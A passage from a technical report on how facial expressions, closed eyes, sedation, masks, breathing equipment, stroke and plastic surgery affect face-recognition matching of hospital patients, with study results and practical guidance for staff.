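| Disgusted | 40.4% | 90.3% | 99.7% | 0.65 |

Disgust gave the largest distances in all three models. For templates scaled to length 1, a distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2, so LResNet100E-IR's average similarity was about 0.87 for surprise and 0.79 for disgust. That model still ranked the right person first at least 99% of the time for every expression.

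Peña and colleagues suspected that networks do worse on expressions that are rare in their training data, but their figures only partly support this. LResNet100E-IR was trained on MS-Celeb-1M, in which disgusted faces (4.6%) are nearly as common as happy ones (5.7%) and far more common than sad ones (0.2%), yet it matched disgusted faces worst. How much an expression distorts the face also seems to matter, and disgust wrinkles the nose, raises the upper lip and narrows the eyes. The network's design makes a large difference too. ResNet-50 found 90% of the disgusted faces and VGG16 found 40%, although both were trained on the same collection.

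Expression barely changed the scores when the software compared two different people. A grimace is therefore much more likely to stop the software from recognizing a patient than to bring up another person's record.

The expression in the reference photo also matters. With LResNet100E-IR, the average distance from an angry face was 0.59 to the same person's neutral photo and 0.68 to their smiling photo. For disgust, the distances were 0.65 and 0.69. A clerk taking a reference photo at admission should ask the patient not to smile.

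### Newer tests

de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues (2022), in *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, compared four neural networks with the best of the older open-source methods they had tested eight years earlier. In the earlier tests, most of the older methods had failed badly when the person's expression changed. The neural networks coped well even with extreme expressions. The researchers concluded that deep learning had mastered strong expressions, though not extreme head positions or very small faces. They marked the landmarks by hand, so the result doesn't show whether a detector would have placed them correctly on a distorted face.

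Kang and colleagues, whose tests of noise and contrast appear above, also used image-generating software to open or close the eyes and mouths in standard photos. Averaged over the 19 models that Kang and colleagues tested, accuracy was as follows:

| Change to the photo | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.4% |
| Eyes closed | 95.7% |
| Eyes opened | 96.0% |
| Mouth opened | 95.9% |
| Mouth closed | 95.9% |

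Using software to close the eyes in a photo appears to lower accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but using it to open them lowers accuracy by 3.4, even though most people in such photos already have their eyes open. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from the software redrawing the face. Before rounding, the two losses differ by only 0.2 points, which may be closer to the true effect of closed eyes.

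Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how expression affects face matching in 2025 or 2026. *FED-Bench* (2026), which tests programs that edit expressions in photos, offers indirect evidence. It checked whether various measures could judge how much an expression had changed, and ArcFace similarity did little better than guessing. This may be because ArcFace templates contain little information about expression. However, editing can also change a person's apparent identity, which would also make ArcFace similarity a poor measure of expression change.

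### What closed eyes hide

Closing the eyes hides the irises, pupils and whites, and changes the shape of the lids and the line of the lashes. The eyebrows, eye sockets and the rest of the face remain visible.

In a picture of 112 × 112 pixels, an open eye about 30 mm wide and 10 mm high covers roughly 17 × 6 pixels, so closing both eyes hides only about 1% of the picture. Merkle and colleagues point out that at this size the texture of an iris is barely visible and hard to tell from a reflection. Losing the shape of the lids may matter more, since surgery that adds a crease to the upper eyelid can noticeably change a person's appearance.

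In 2022, Merkle and colleagues found no research on how closed eyes affect matching. In the later Hiroshima trial, closed eyes alone lowered the average score by only 0.018.

Older software had more trouble with closed eyes because it aligned the face by finding the eyes. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) describes frontal, evenly lit pictures that ordinary quality measures would rate as good but that matched poorly. The eye detector had misplaced the closed eyes, so the software aligned the face wrongly. According to Merkle and colleagues, modern landmark finders can locate both open and closed eyes.

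### Checks that turn away unconscious patients

An app may reject an unconscious patient before it compares any faces. Many banking apps include liveness detection, which is meant to stop someone from logging in with a printed photo of the account holder. Some of these checks require a blink. Some phones require open eyes so that nobody can unlock them by holding them up to a sleeping owner.

*AFFDEX 2.0* (2022) describes expression-recognition software that scores how closed the eyes are in each video frame. The software counts a blink when the score rises above a threshold and falls below it again within a set time. An unconscious patient's score starts above the threshold and stays there, so the patient cannot pass the app's blink test, even if their template would have matched perfectly.

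Picture-quality checks can cause the same problem. A draft of ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard for face picture quality, includes checks for open eyes, a closed mouth and a neutral expression, according to Yang's (2023) presentation on NIST's tests. NIST reported in 2023 that open eyes were among the features that developers' quality software measured most often.

An earlier draft of the standard measured the eyes like this:

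eye openness = smaller of the two gaps between the lids / distance between the eyes

In a face whose eyes are 63 mm apart, an open eye with a 10 mm gap scores about 0.16 and a closed eye scores 0. The formula uses the smaller gap, so a face with one swollen eye can fail the check even when the other eye is wide open.

The standard for passport photos allows a gap between the lips of less than half the thickness of the lower lip. If the lower lip is 10 mm thick, a mouth hanging open by 5 mm fails.

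These checks make sense for someone who can respond. NIST says software for taking passport photos should flag an open mouth immediately, so that the person can close it. A sedated patient can't follow the prompt, and staff should not lift the patient's eyelids or push up the jaw to pass the app's checks.

A hospital should therefore ask its supplier to turn off the blink, open-eye and closed-mouth requirements for bedside pictures, but it can keep them for reference photos of patients who are awake. A nurse holding the camera can see that the patient is a real person, so a bedside scan needs a proof-of-life check less than an app that people use alone at home.

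The hospital also needs to test the whole app, since a supplier's false non-match rate excludes these refusals. Tests on awake volunteers won't reveal the problem, because volunteers can blink when asked. There seem to be no published figures on how often these checks reject unconscious patients.

### The slack face of sedation

Sedation and deep unconsciousness relax the muscles that hold the mouth closed. The lips part, and the jaw drops, lengthening the lower face and flattening the cheeks. We found no test of how a slack face affects matching sedated adults to their own reference photos.

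An open mouth alone is unlikely to cause many failures with current software. Merkle and colleagues cite a study in which an open mouth significantly reduced accuracy but a slight smile made little difference. That study used simple statistical methods that predate neural networks. Merkle and colleagues expect current networks to be much less affected, because their training photos include many open mouths.

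People often open their mouths in surprise, and surprised faces were the closest to neutral ones in LResNet100E-IR. But surprise also raises the eyebrows and widens the eyes, while a sedated patient's eyes are closed and the whole face is slack. A hanging jaw may reduce accuracy more when combined with other changes, as closed eyes did in the Hiroshima trial. That trial could not show this because its patients were only pretending to sleep.

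If a sedated patient's photo doesn't match, another from the same angle probably won't either, because the face will look much the same. When sedation is planned, staff can take a second reference photo once the patient is asleep, just as they can take one of a patient lying down.

### Grimaces of pain

People in pain commonly lower the brow, tighten or close the eyes, wrinkle the nose and raise the upper lip. The brow and eyes look like those of an angry face, and the nose and lip like those of a disgusted one. Anger and disgust were the two expressions furthest from neutral for all three of Peña and colleagues' models, so pain may be harder to match than most expressions.

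No identity-matching test of people in pain was found either. The closest substitute is posed disgust, and the best of Peña and colleagues' three models missed fewer than 1% of those faces. But Merkle and colleagues cite research in which people avoided recognition by state-of-the-art systems by deliberately pulling extreme faces. A patient is unlikely to make the most effective grimace by chance, but may also be wearing an oxygen mask or turning away from the camera. Peña and colleagues' pictures were frontal, sharp and evenly lit, so they expected expressions to reduce accuracy more when combined with such changes.

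Unlike a slack face, a grimace often passes within seconds. Staff can wait for the face to relax when the pain eases, or record a short video and choose the sharp frame in which the face is most relaxed. If the pain is constant, they can try again after treating it. They should never delay pain relief to get a better picture, or ask a patient in severe pain to keep their face still.

### Sixty-two children in Seoul

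The children's hospital study in Seoul is the only published test of face matching on anaesthetised patients that we found. Jeon and colleagues enrolled 62 children, most of them plastic surgery patients, with an average age of 5. Many children come to the plastic surgery department for burns or birth defects.

Thirty of the children were outpatients, all of them conscious. Staff enrolled them on arrival and scanned them again in the examination room and at their other appointments. The app recognised them in all 136 checks.

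The other 32 were inpatients, including one in intensive care. Staff scanned them at the entrance to the operating room, inside it and during recovery. In the operating room, 31 of them were unconscious under anaesthetic, and the app recognised them there. It recognised the patient in 149 of the 150 inpatient checks, including checks after facial surgery. It failed once, with a girl whose face was under a compression bandage after her operation.

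The often-quoted success rate of 99.7% (285 of 286 checks) comes mainly from children who were awake or recovering. If staff scanned each anaesthetised child once in the operating room, only 31 of the 286 checks involved an unconscious patient. An app that failed on 9% of such patients would still recognise 31 in a row about one time in twenty.

Staff took the reference photos of the 24 day-surgery patients on the day of the operation and those of the other inpatients the day before. The study therefore didn't test how well the app matches older photos, such as passport photos, taken before a patient aged or lost weight.

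The gallery was also small. The researchers counted comparisons only with children who had already enrolled, so the number per check grew during the study. The app made no false matches in 8,613 such comparisons, but over 286 checks that is an average of only about 30 other children per check. Staff confirmed each child's identity in the usual way before every scan, so the study did not test whether the app could identify an unknown patient.

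The app was most sensitive to light. If staff enrolled a child in bright light and later scanned the child somewhere darker, or with light from a different side, recognition could take up to five minutes instead of the usual half second. Five minutes is too long for a check before giving a drug in an emergency. Jeon and colleagues do not report how often these delays happened.

The software is now old. It ran on a Samsung Galaxy Note 3, a phone from 2013, and compared the positions of facial landmarks, giving extra weight to the eyes and nose. This may make it less affected by a hanging jaw than a method that gives the mouth equal weight, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't describe any tape, masks or breathing tubes on the children's faces during the scans. At least one author worked for Oezsoft, the company that supplied the recognition engine.

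Changes in light would probably affect a current neural network less. A hospital could repeat the test on adults by photographing each patient just before and after the anaesthetic takes effect, with the same camera and light. Any drop in the score would come mostly from the closed eyes and slack muscles, provided staff took the second picture before taping the eyes or inserting a breathing tube.

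## Masks, breathing equipment and dressings

A mask, a breathing tube or a dressing hides part of the face and adds edges, colours and reflections that the reference photo doesn't have. Most research on covered faces dates from the COVID-19 pandemic and concerns surgical masks. Few studies have tested faces with oxygen masks, tape or eye pads.

### What a mask takes away

A properly worn surgical mask hides the tip of the nose, the mouth and the chin. Golob (2022), in *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance*, found that masks made it harder for older programs to find the face, place the landmarks and recognise the person.

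The mask makes alignment less accurate because it hides three of the five landmarks typically used (the tip of the nose and both corners of the mouth). The software has to estimate their positions or rely on the eyes alone, so an error in locating an eye affects alignment more.

### How software copes

Some systems first check whether the face is masked and then choose what to compare. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, outline how this could work. From an uncovered face, the software computes one template for the whole face and another for the region around the eyes. From a masked face, it computes only the eye-region template. It compares whole-face templates when both faces are uncovered, and eye-region templates in all other cases. A hospital that has stored only whole-face templates would need its reference photos to compute the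 eye-region templates.

Developers can also train the network on masked faces, usually by drawing masks onto ordinary training photos. *A realistic approach to generate masked faces* (2021) compared recognition models trained with and without such pictures and reported that those trained with them were more accurate on masked faces. A network trained this way learns to depend more on the eyes and eyebrows.

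Both methods work only if the eye region is visible, so they are of little use for a patient with a pad over one eye.

### Why covering both photos is different

A mask in one photo makes two photos of the same person less alike. Masks in both photos also make photos of different people more alike, because the photos have a mask in common.

A simple example shows the effect. Suppose one person's template is (1, 0, 0), a stranger's is (0, 1, 0), and a mask adds 1 to the third number of anyone who wears it. The cosine similarities are then:

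| Masks | Same person | Two strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither photo | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One photo | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Both photos | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.40, the software would make no mistakes with one mask but would match the strangers when both wear one.

Ngan and colleagues found the same pattern with real masks, though the effects were less consistent. When only the new photo was masked, the false match rate usually fell slightly, by less than a factor of two. When both photos were masked, many algorithms rejected fewer same-person pairs, but most had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher at the same threshold. Only two algorithms, from the developers Idemia and Pensees, kept roughly the same false match rate whichever photos were masked.

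A hospital could have this problem if it photographs patients in masks at admission, for example during an outbreak. In the earlier example of searching among the 500 people in the building, if the patient and everyone in the reference photos wore masks, the chance of a false match would rise from 1 in 2,000 to between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20. Staff should replace a reference photo taken in a mask as soon as the patient can safely uncover their face.

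### NIST's two studies in 2020

NIST measured the effect of masks twice in 2020. In July, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) tested 89 algorithms submitted before the pandemic. The November report added newer algorithms, for a total of 152.

Both studies used 6.2 million photos from US immigration and border records. The reference photos were good-quality portraits of people applying for visas and other immigration benefits. The probe photos came from webcams at border crossings, and the researchers drew masks on them digitally. Each algorithm was therefore tested on the same travellers with and without a mask, so only the mask could explain the difference in its results.

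The threshold allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons. The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of uncovered faces and about 5% of faces with the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face. Many others missed far more masked faces. Some newer algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of uncovered faces missed between 10% and 40% of masked ones. For older algorithms, the range was 20% to 50%.

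A presentation by NIST (2020) shows that masks can affect products very differently. A wide, light-blue mask at normal height raised one algorithm's failure rate from 0.4% to 2.4% and another's from 1% to 43%. A hospital that compared the two only on uncovered faces would have seen little difference.

These failure rates include pictures in which the software found no face. A few algorithms failed to produce a template from almost all masked pictures. Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help in such cases. A traveller can correct a bad angle or expression, but will still be wearing the mask in the next picture.

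### How much the size, shape and colour matter

The researchers drew each mask at three heights. The table shows how many times more often the median algorithm failed to match a masked face than an uncovered one.

| Top edge of the mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Newer algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | about 10 times | about 6 times |
| Normal height, over the nose | about 25 times | about 20 times |
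| Close to the eyes | about 36 times | about 30 times |

Uncovering the nose makes a large difference even if the mouth stays hidden. By these factors, a newer algorithm that misses 1% of uncovered faces would miss 20% with the mask at normal height and 6% with it below the nose. NIST included the lowest position because some users could reasonably ask people to pull their masks down that far briefly.

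Wide masks that stretch across the cheeks caused about 1.5 times as many failures as rounder N95-type masks. Many algorithms also did worse with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones.

NIST doesn't know why mask colour matters. The researchers added the masks to existing photos, so camera exposure cannot explain the result, and the software itself must respond differently to the colours. A real black mask can also cause a camera to overexpose the skin around the eyes, which could add to the effect.

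### How far the gap has closed

Developers have since made large improvements. NIST continued the mask test after 2020. The latest available figures appear to be in Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, which summarizes the results as of 20 December 2023.

| Date of results | Best on uncovered faces | Best on masked faces |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 0.3% to 0.5% missed | 2.4% to 5% missed |
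| March 2023 | 0.15% | 0.72% |
| December 2023 | 0.13% | 0.60% |

For the best algorithms, a mask caused at least 20 extra failures per 1,000 comparisons in 2020 and about 5 in late 2023, when comparisons were still over four times as likely to fail with a mask as without one. In March 2023, the best algorithm missed 0.31% of faces turned by 45° or more, less than half the rate for masked faces.

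The threshold behind the 2023 figures is somewhat uncertain. Neurotechnology gives the false match rate as one in a million, which would make the test stricter than in 2020. But the company also says the mask test uses a different false match rate from NIST's main test, and then gives one in a million for both. The true figure may be one in 100,000, as in 2020, which would make the comparison with 2020 fairer but the improvement slightly smaller than it looks.

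The figures also cover only the leading algorithms. Neurotechnology's own algorithm came third with 0.75%, and the summary gives no median, so a hospital cannot tell from it how well an average product performs. Neurotechnology's October 2026 account of NIST's main one-to-one test lists six kinds of comparison, none of them with masks, so an excellent recent NIST result quoted by a supplier is probably for uncovered faces.

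### Tests with real masks

Unlike masks drawn onto photos, which fit neatly and cast no shadow, real masks gape, crease, slip and reflect light, and they can disrupt a camera's focus and exposure. Damer, Grebe and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance*, built an early database of people in real masks to study such effects. Later researchers compared real masks with drawn ones.

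The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (2021) reports that this rate was 59% lower with drawn masks than with real ones for ArcFace, and 41% lower for a commercial product. The difference varies between programs. *Masked Face Recognition* (2021) reports rates of 18.9% with real masks and 7.7% with drawn ones for a model called VGGFace, but 15.6% and 15.4% for another model, SphereFace.

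If the ratios of 1.7 and 2.4 also applied to the best algorithm of 2023, its failure rate would rise from 0.60% to roughly 1% to 1.5% with real masks. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratios come from older software and a much looser threshold.

In 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 60 combinations of camera and matching software on 582 volunteers in a mock airport, with and without real masks. The median system identified about 93% of people without masks, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%*. With masks, the median was about 77% and the best system reached 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*.

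The 2021 test involved 601 people and 50 combinations of camera and matching system. On average, the systems identified 95% of people without masks and 86% with them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. Three quarters of all errors, masked and unmasked together, arose while taking the photo and the rest in matching. The cameras had less than five seconds per person and no operator. A nurse who can spot a bad photo and retake it should avoid some of the photo errors.

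AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that masks also widened racial differences in the systems' performance, even among the better systems. Without masks, 32 of the 60 systems in the 2020 test photographed and matched at least 95% of white volunteers, but only 22 did so for Black volunteers.

The Hiroshima trial also used real masks. It measured the combined effect of wearing a mask, closing the eyes and lying down, which is more relevant to a ward than any of these airport tests.

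### What hospital equipment hides

No published test appears to measure separately how any of the coverings below affects face matching. The last column lists the closest evidence.

| Covering | What it hides or changes | Closest evidence on matching |
|---|---|---|
| Clear oxygen mask | Fog and glare blur the nose, mouth and chin; straps cross the cheeks | Tests with surgical masks |
| Nasal oxygen or feeding tube | Nostrils, part of the upper lip and a strip of cheek | None for a tube alone |
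| Breathing tube through the mouth | Lips, corners of the mouth and taped areas of cheek; the mouth stays open | Anaesthetised children in Seoul, whose equipment Jeon and colleagues don't describe |
| CPAP mask | Nose and often the mouth; sometimes the bridge of the nose and part of the forehead | NIST's highest drawn masks |
| Neck collar | Chin and part of the jaw | None |
| Bandage | Anything from the hairline to most of the face | One failed scan in Seoul |
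| Eye pad | One eye, its socket and often the eyebrow | None |

A **clear oxygen mask** leaves the mouth partly visible, which may or may not help. The plastic distorts the outline of the lips and reflects lamps as bright spots. It also fogs when the patient breathes out and clears when they breathe in, so pictures taken a second apart can look different. Software that checks for masks may have been trained only on opaque ones. If it treats the face as uncovered, the system will compare the whole face, including the fogged area, and may apply the stricter threshold meant for unmasked patients. In Hiroshima, that threshold would have nearly tripled the estimated number of failures among masked patients.

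**Nasal tubes** hide the least of the face. A thin oxygen tube crosses the upper lip and runs over the cheeks to the ears, leaving the eyes and most of the nose and mouth in view. A feeding tube comes out of one nostril and is usually taped to the nose or cheek. With good software, these tubes should reduce accuracy less than a surgical mask does, but they could still disrupt face detection or shift a landmark. *Challenges and prospects of visual contactless physiological monitoring in clinical study* notes that oxygen tubes and their fixings lie across different parts of patients' faces, and that common landmark tools usually don't work on covered or sideways faces.

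A **breathing tube** hides part of the face and also changes its shape. It holds the mouth open, and the tape or plastic holder can pull the lips to one side and press into the cheeks. During an operation, staff often tape the eyes shut, which covers part of the region that mask-tolerant software relies on. A tracheostomy tube, which enters through the neck, covers much less of the face.

**CPAP masks** deliver air under pressure to keep the airways open. Small ones cover only the nose, larger ones reach from the bridge of the nose to the chin, and the largest also cover the eyes with clear plastic. They seal tightly enough to dent the skin, and some have a support that rests on the forehead. NIST's factor of about 30 for masks close to the eyes is probably a more realistic starting point for a large CPAP mask than the factor of 20 for normal surgical masks, but nobody has tested this.

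A **collar** reduces accuracy less because it covers the chin and jaw, which are already hidden in most masked-face tests that software now passes. A **bandage** around the head may hide only the hair and forehead, but if it also covers the eyebrows, it hides features that matter a good deal when the lower face is covered too.

An **eye pad** causes a different problem from a mask because it can interfere with alignment, which usually needs both eyes. Software that guesses the position of the hidden eye may tilt or resize the face. Neither of NIST's 2020 reports tested eye coverings. When a patient wears a pad and an oxygen mask, only one eye and part of the forehead are clearly visible, so staff can conclude almost nothing from a "no match".

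### What intensive care studies add

Researchers have filmed many patients wearing this equipment, mostly to measure pain or pulse. Their programs must first find the face, so some of their failures would also stop an identity check.

The face detector in *Detecting Visual Cues in the Intensive Care Unit* (2023) was unreliable, especially when patients had a ventilator or feeding tube on the face. In *Facial Action Unit Detection on ICU Data for Pain Assessment* (2020), medical devices and awkward head positions interfered with the detection of facial landmarks. The program Dlib found no landmarks in some pictures because the camera had to be placed too far from the bed. A nurse with a tablet can get close enough to avoid the distance problem, but medical devices on the face can still interfere.

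Detectors trained for hospitals may do better. *NeoLoc-68* (2026) describes a landmark finder for newborns, built from 37,459 photos in public collections and 1,123 hand-marked frames of babies in hospital. Before its final adjustment, it missed 5.3% of the faces in the hospital test pictures, the lowest rate of all the programs compared. A matcher could not have identified the babies in those pictures, because it would never have received their faces.

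The closest study to an identity test took place in a surgical intensive care unit in Florida. In *The Intelligent ICU*, Davoudi, Malhotra and colleagues (2018) recruited 22 patients, excluded five and filmed the other 17 for up to a week. They used FaceNet, a face recognition network from 2015, to distinguish the patient from the visitors and staff in the room. Its mean average precision was 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means the program found all the right faces and no wrong ones.

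The figure was 0.75 for delirious patients and 0.82 for the others. Equipment may explain some of the difference. All the delirious patients had orders for continuous tube feeding, compared with half of the others, so more of them may have had a tube on the face. But there were only four delirious patients and eight who were never delirious, and Davoudi and colleagues give no separate results for patients with tubes, masks or bandages.

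Telling a patient from a few people in a room is also much easier than finding them in a database of 200,000. If an old network had trouble with the easier task, a hospital should not expect a database search to work on patients wearing breathing equipment until someone has tested it.

### Why surgical-mask results don't carry over

Suppliers often say their software can recognise masked faces, and for surgical masks many of them are right. To do this, the software must be able to see the eyes and eyebrows, detect the covering, and have been trained on similar coverings. Hospital equipment often doesn't meet these conditions.

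The people in mask tests are also awake, upright and looking at the camera. A patient with a breathing tube is usually lying down with closed eyes, and the equipment may have been in place for days, leaving marks and swelling. A surgical mask hides the lower face but doesn't change the visible part much, whereas tight straps and tape can pull on the cheeks, nose and eyelids.

Developers could train networks on hospital coverings much as they did on surgical masks. *Non-Contact Physiological Monitoring in Pediatric Intensive Care Units* (2026) describes a program for measuring a child's pulse on camera that adds seven kinds of obstruction to videos of faces, including tubes, rectangles of tape, the edges of blankets and oxygen masks that cover 70% of the width of the face. During training, the share of clips with an obstruction rises from none to half, and the obstructions grow from 10% to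 40% of the face. A network that identifies patients could learn from similar images. Hospitals can ask whether their supplier has trained its network this way, but should still ask for results from real equipment, given how much tests with drawn masks understated the loss of accuracy from real ones.

### Lift it, work around it or leave it

An ordinary surgical mask is the easiest covering to deal with, because the patient or a nurse can lower it for a few seconds if it isn't needed to protect other people from an infection. Uncovering the whole face is best, but pulling the mask below the nose helps a good deal. If the patient may have tuberculosis or another airborne infection, the mask should stay on unless the photographer has suitable protection and nobody else is close by.

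A patient wearing an oxygen mask may need the oxygen continuously. There seems to be no published guidance on interrupting oxygen for an identity photo, so the treating clinician should decide whether the mask can come off. Some patients on low-flow oxygen take the mask off to eat or drink, and staff can take the photo then. For others, the clinician may be willing to switch to a nasal tube, which uncovers the mouth without stopping the oxygen.

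Staff should never remove oxygen for a photo if the patient is struggling to breathe, has a low or falling oxygen level, or needs a high flow. The same applies to anyone rescued from a fire or suspected of having carbon monoxide poisoning. An ordinary finger sensor can show a normal oxygen level in these patients even when their blood is carrying far too little.

CPAP masks should also stay on. Lifting one releases the pressure, and parts of the lung may collapse and take time to reopen after the mask is back on. Nobody should loosen the tape on a breathing tube for a photo, because the patient can die within minutes if the tube slips out. Dressings over burns, skin grafts, bleeding wounds or injured eyes should stay on until the next planned change.

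If the clinician agrees to lift a covering, the photographer should first open the app, frame the face and adjust the light. They can then take several pictures quickly and put the covering back before the software finishes comparing them, because the patient shouldn't go without oxygen while staff wait for a result.

When the covering has to stay on, the best picture shows both eyes and the bridge of the nose. Loose tubing can sometimes be moved off the cheek without changing its connections or tape. If the mask is transparent, the photographer can wait for the fog to clear as the patient breathes in, and move a lamp slightly to one side to shift its reflection. Flash usually makes the glare worse.

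If two or three pictures fail, staff should identify the patient another way. They can identify a known inpatient by wristband without touching the face. For an unknown patient, finding the right record may be more important, but so is uninterrupted oxygen. Belongings or relatives may identify the patient while treatment continues.

If a patient will wear the same equipment for weeks, staff could take a second reference photo with it on. This should raise the score in later checks, but it may also make the patient look more like others with the same equipment. If the false match rate rose by a factor of 100, as it did for some algorithms when both photos showed masks, a threshold meant to allow one false match in 1,000 would allow one in ten. A threshold meant for one in 100,000 would keep the rate at one in 1,000. The hospital should therefore use a stricter threshold for these photos and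 leave them out of any gallery that staff search to identify unknown patients.

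## Stroke, swelling, injury and surgery

After a stroke, a broken cheekbone or an operation, the patient's face no longer looks the way it did in the reference photo. A nurse can lower a mask or wait for a grimace to pass, but retaking the photo won't correct this mismatch.

Stroke matters most for identification because it can take away a person's speech and alter their face within minutes. A search of medical and computing papers found no test of whether software can match people to photos taken before a stroke, or before facial palsy from another cause. Any estimate for stroke patients therefore has to rely on studies of how palsy changes a face and on matching tests of people whose faces differ for other reasons.

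### What a stroke does to the face

Each half of the brain controls the muscles of the lower face on the opposite side. The forehead muscles get signals from both halves, so they can keep working when a stroke damages one half. A typical stroke therefore flattens the fold between the nose and mouth and lowers one corner of the mouth, but the patient can still wrinkle their forehead. Doctors call this pattern central facial palsy.

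In Bell's palsy, the damage is to the facial nerve itself, which controls all the muscles of expression on one side of the face. The brow, eyelids and mouth weaken, and the eye may not close. *Intelligent Bell facial paralysis assessment* notes that most cases improve significantly within a few weeks. While it lasts, Bell's palsy may make face matching harder than a stroke does, because it also changes the area around the eye.

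*Managing Facial Palsy After Stroke* (Eroglu, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found facial palsy in 45% to 60% of patients soon after a stroke. *Comparison of the clinical efficacy of different acupuncture methods* gives a lower range of 30% to 50%.

The most detailed description comes from a Thai study, *Analysis of Upper Facial Weakness in Central Facial Palsy* (2025). Wongwandee and Hongdusit filmed 108 patients, typically two to three days after a stroke, and compared the two sides of each face. They found some weakness in 92. The table shows how many of those 92 had a visible difference between the sides.

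| Part of the face or movement | Patients with a difference |
|---|---|
| At rest: fold between nose and mouth | 61% |
| At rest: corner of the mouth | 43% |
| At rest: eye opening | 25% |
| Smiling with an open mouth | 86% |
| Snarling | 66% |
| Closing the eyes tightly (force) | 42% |
| Wrinkling the forehead | 35% |
| Closing the eyes gently | 16% |

The palsy shows much more in movement than at rest. Paramedics often ask a patient to smile when they suspect a stroke, so they should take the identity photo before or after that test, while the face is relaxed. Many faces will still differ from the reference photo, though usually only slightly. Only 7 of the 92 patients had completely lost the fold beside the nose.

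Stroke can weaken the upper face, despite the rule that it spares the forehead. In the Thai study, 70 of the 92 patients (76%) had some upper-face weakness, although it was generally milder than in the lower face. Earlier studies found such weakness in 7% to 54% of patients. The new figure is higher partly because a slight difference in any one of six upper-face tests counted as weakness, and even healthy faces aren't perfectly symmetrical.

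Most of these patients had mild strokes, with a median score of 2 on a severity scale that runs to 42. Wongwandee and Hongdusit excluded anyone who had a breathing tube or could not follow instructions, the patients a hospital would most want to identify by face. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of upper-face weakness by 42%, so severe strokes probably affect the eye region more often.

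### How far a droop moves the landmarks

If a stroke lowers one corner of the mouth by 5 mm, that corner moves by about 3 pixels in a small picture with the eyes 35 pixels apart. Software that fits the eyes, nose and mouth to a standard pattern would tilt the whole face by about 1° and shrink it by about 2% to compensate. A broad smile moves both corners about twice as far, and current networks recognize smiling faces well.

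This assumes that the software finds the drooping corner. *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (2019) tested a landmark finder trained on a standard collection of photos. Its average error, adjusted for size, was 7.09 for healthy people and 8.56 for patients with facial palsy. The obvious mistakes were along the lips and the outline of the face. Retraining it on photos that included palsy patients reduced the error for patients to 6.03 and hardly changed the error for healthy people.

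The program used an older method than today's neural networks, which may make smaller errors. Its errors also covered many more points than the five that face matching typically uses. But two of those five are the corners of the mouth, so a hospital should ask whether its supplier has tested the landmark finder on faces with palsy.

### Faces before and after plastic surgery

Cosmetic surgery provides the best evidence on matching a permanently altered face to an old photo. For *Plastic Surgery* (2020), Rathgeb, Dogan and colleagues collected before-and-after photos of 638 people from the web. The photos were frontal and roughly passport quality, with neutral expressions. The researchers compared each pair using ArcFace and a commercial program, Cognitec FaceVACS, with thresholds that allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons.

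For ArcFace, that threshold was 0.36. The first row of the table shows its results for people who had no surgery.

| Operation | People | Average ArcFace score | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0.726 | 0 |
| Facelift | 98 | 0.606 | 0 |
| Eyelids | 131 | 0.604 | 0 |
| Eyebrows | 128 | 0.574 | 2 |
| Nose | 174 | 0.569 | 0 |
| Facial bones | 107 | about 0.55 | 0 |
| All operations | 638 | 0.580 | 2 |

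(The paper prints 0.933 for facial bones, which repeats Cognitec's figure. The average for all operations implies about 0.55.)

Cognitec's program missed nobody. ArcFace missed two people, or 0.3%, even though the average score was 0.146 lower after surgery. That drop was about 40% of the gap between the starting scores and the threshold. As with the unmasked patients in Hiroshima, most scores started far enough above the threshold to fall a long way without changing the result.

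Surgery may not have caused the whole drop. The photos of people without surgery came from two research collections, while the surgery photos came from many websites, so differences in cameras, make-up and the time between photos could also have lowered the scores.

Older software did far worse. In a 2010 test on another surgery collection, the best method put the right person first in 54% of searches, while ArcFace did so in 99.5% on the same collection. A hospital shouldn't rely on warnings from before 2015 that face recognition fails after surgery, or assume that an old product will do as well as ArcFace.

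Operations on the facial bones lowered the scores most. Some were part of feminisation surgery, which makes a face look more typically female. In one case, Cognitec's sex estimate changed from male to female, and both programs scored the before and after photos closer to photos of two strangers. This matters for patients whose passport or hospital photo predates their transition.

A larger, more recent study, *Automated Assessment of Aesthetic Outcomes in Facial Plastic Surgery* (Varghaei, Abraham-Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It used AdaFace on photos of 1,259 patients. At a stricter threshold, with one false match in 10,000 comparisons, AdaFace correctly matched 99.6%. In a group of 366 people who had only had nose surgery, it matched 99.5%.

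These photos came from surgeons' public Instagram posts, and the researchers favoured surgeons who framed their pictures consistently. Surgeons also choose which results to post, so patients with complications, heavy swelling or unflattering pictures are probably missing, and a hospital is more likely to see those patients.

Surgery and stroke also tend to change a face in opposite directions. Varghaei and colleagues analysed 989 of the patients further and found that 71% had a more symmetrical face, a younger-looking face or both after the operation. A stroke makes the face less symmetrical. Networks are trained mostly on fairly symmetrical faces, so they may recognise a face more accurately after surgery than after a stroke, even when both move the features by the same distance.

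### Expression software and lopsided faces

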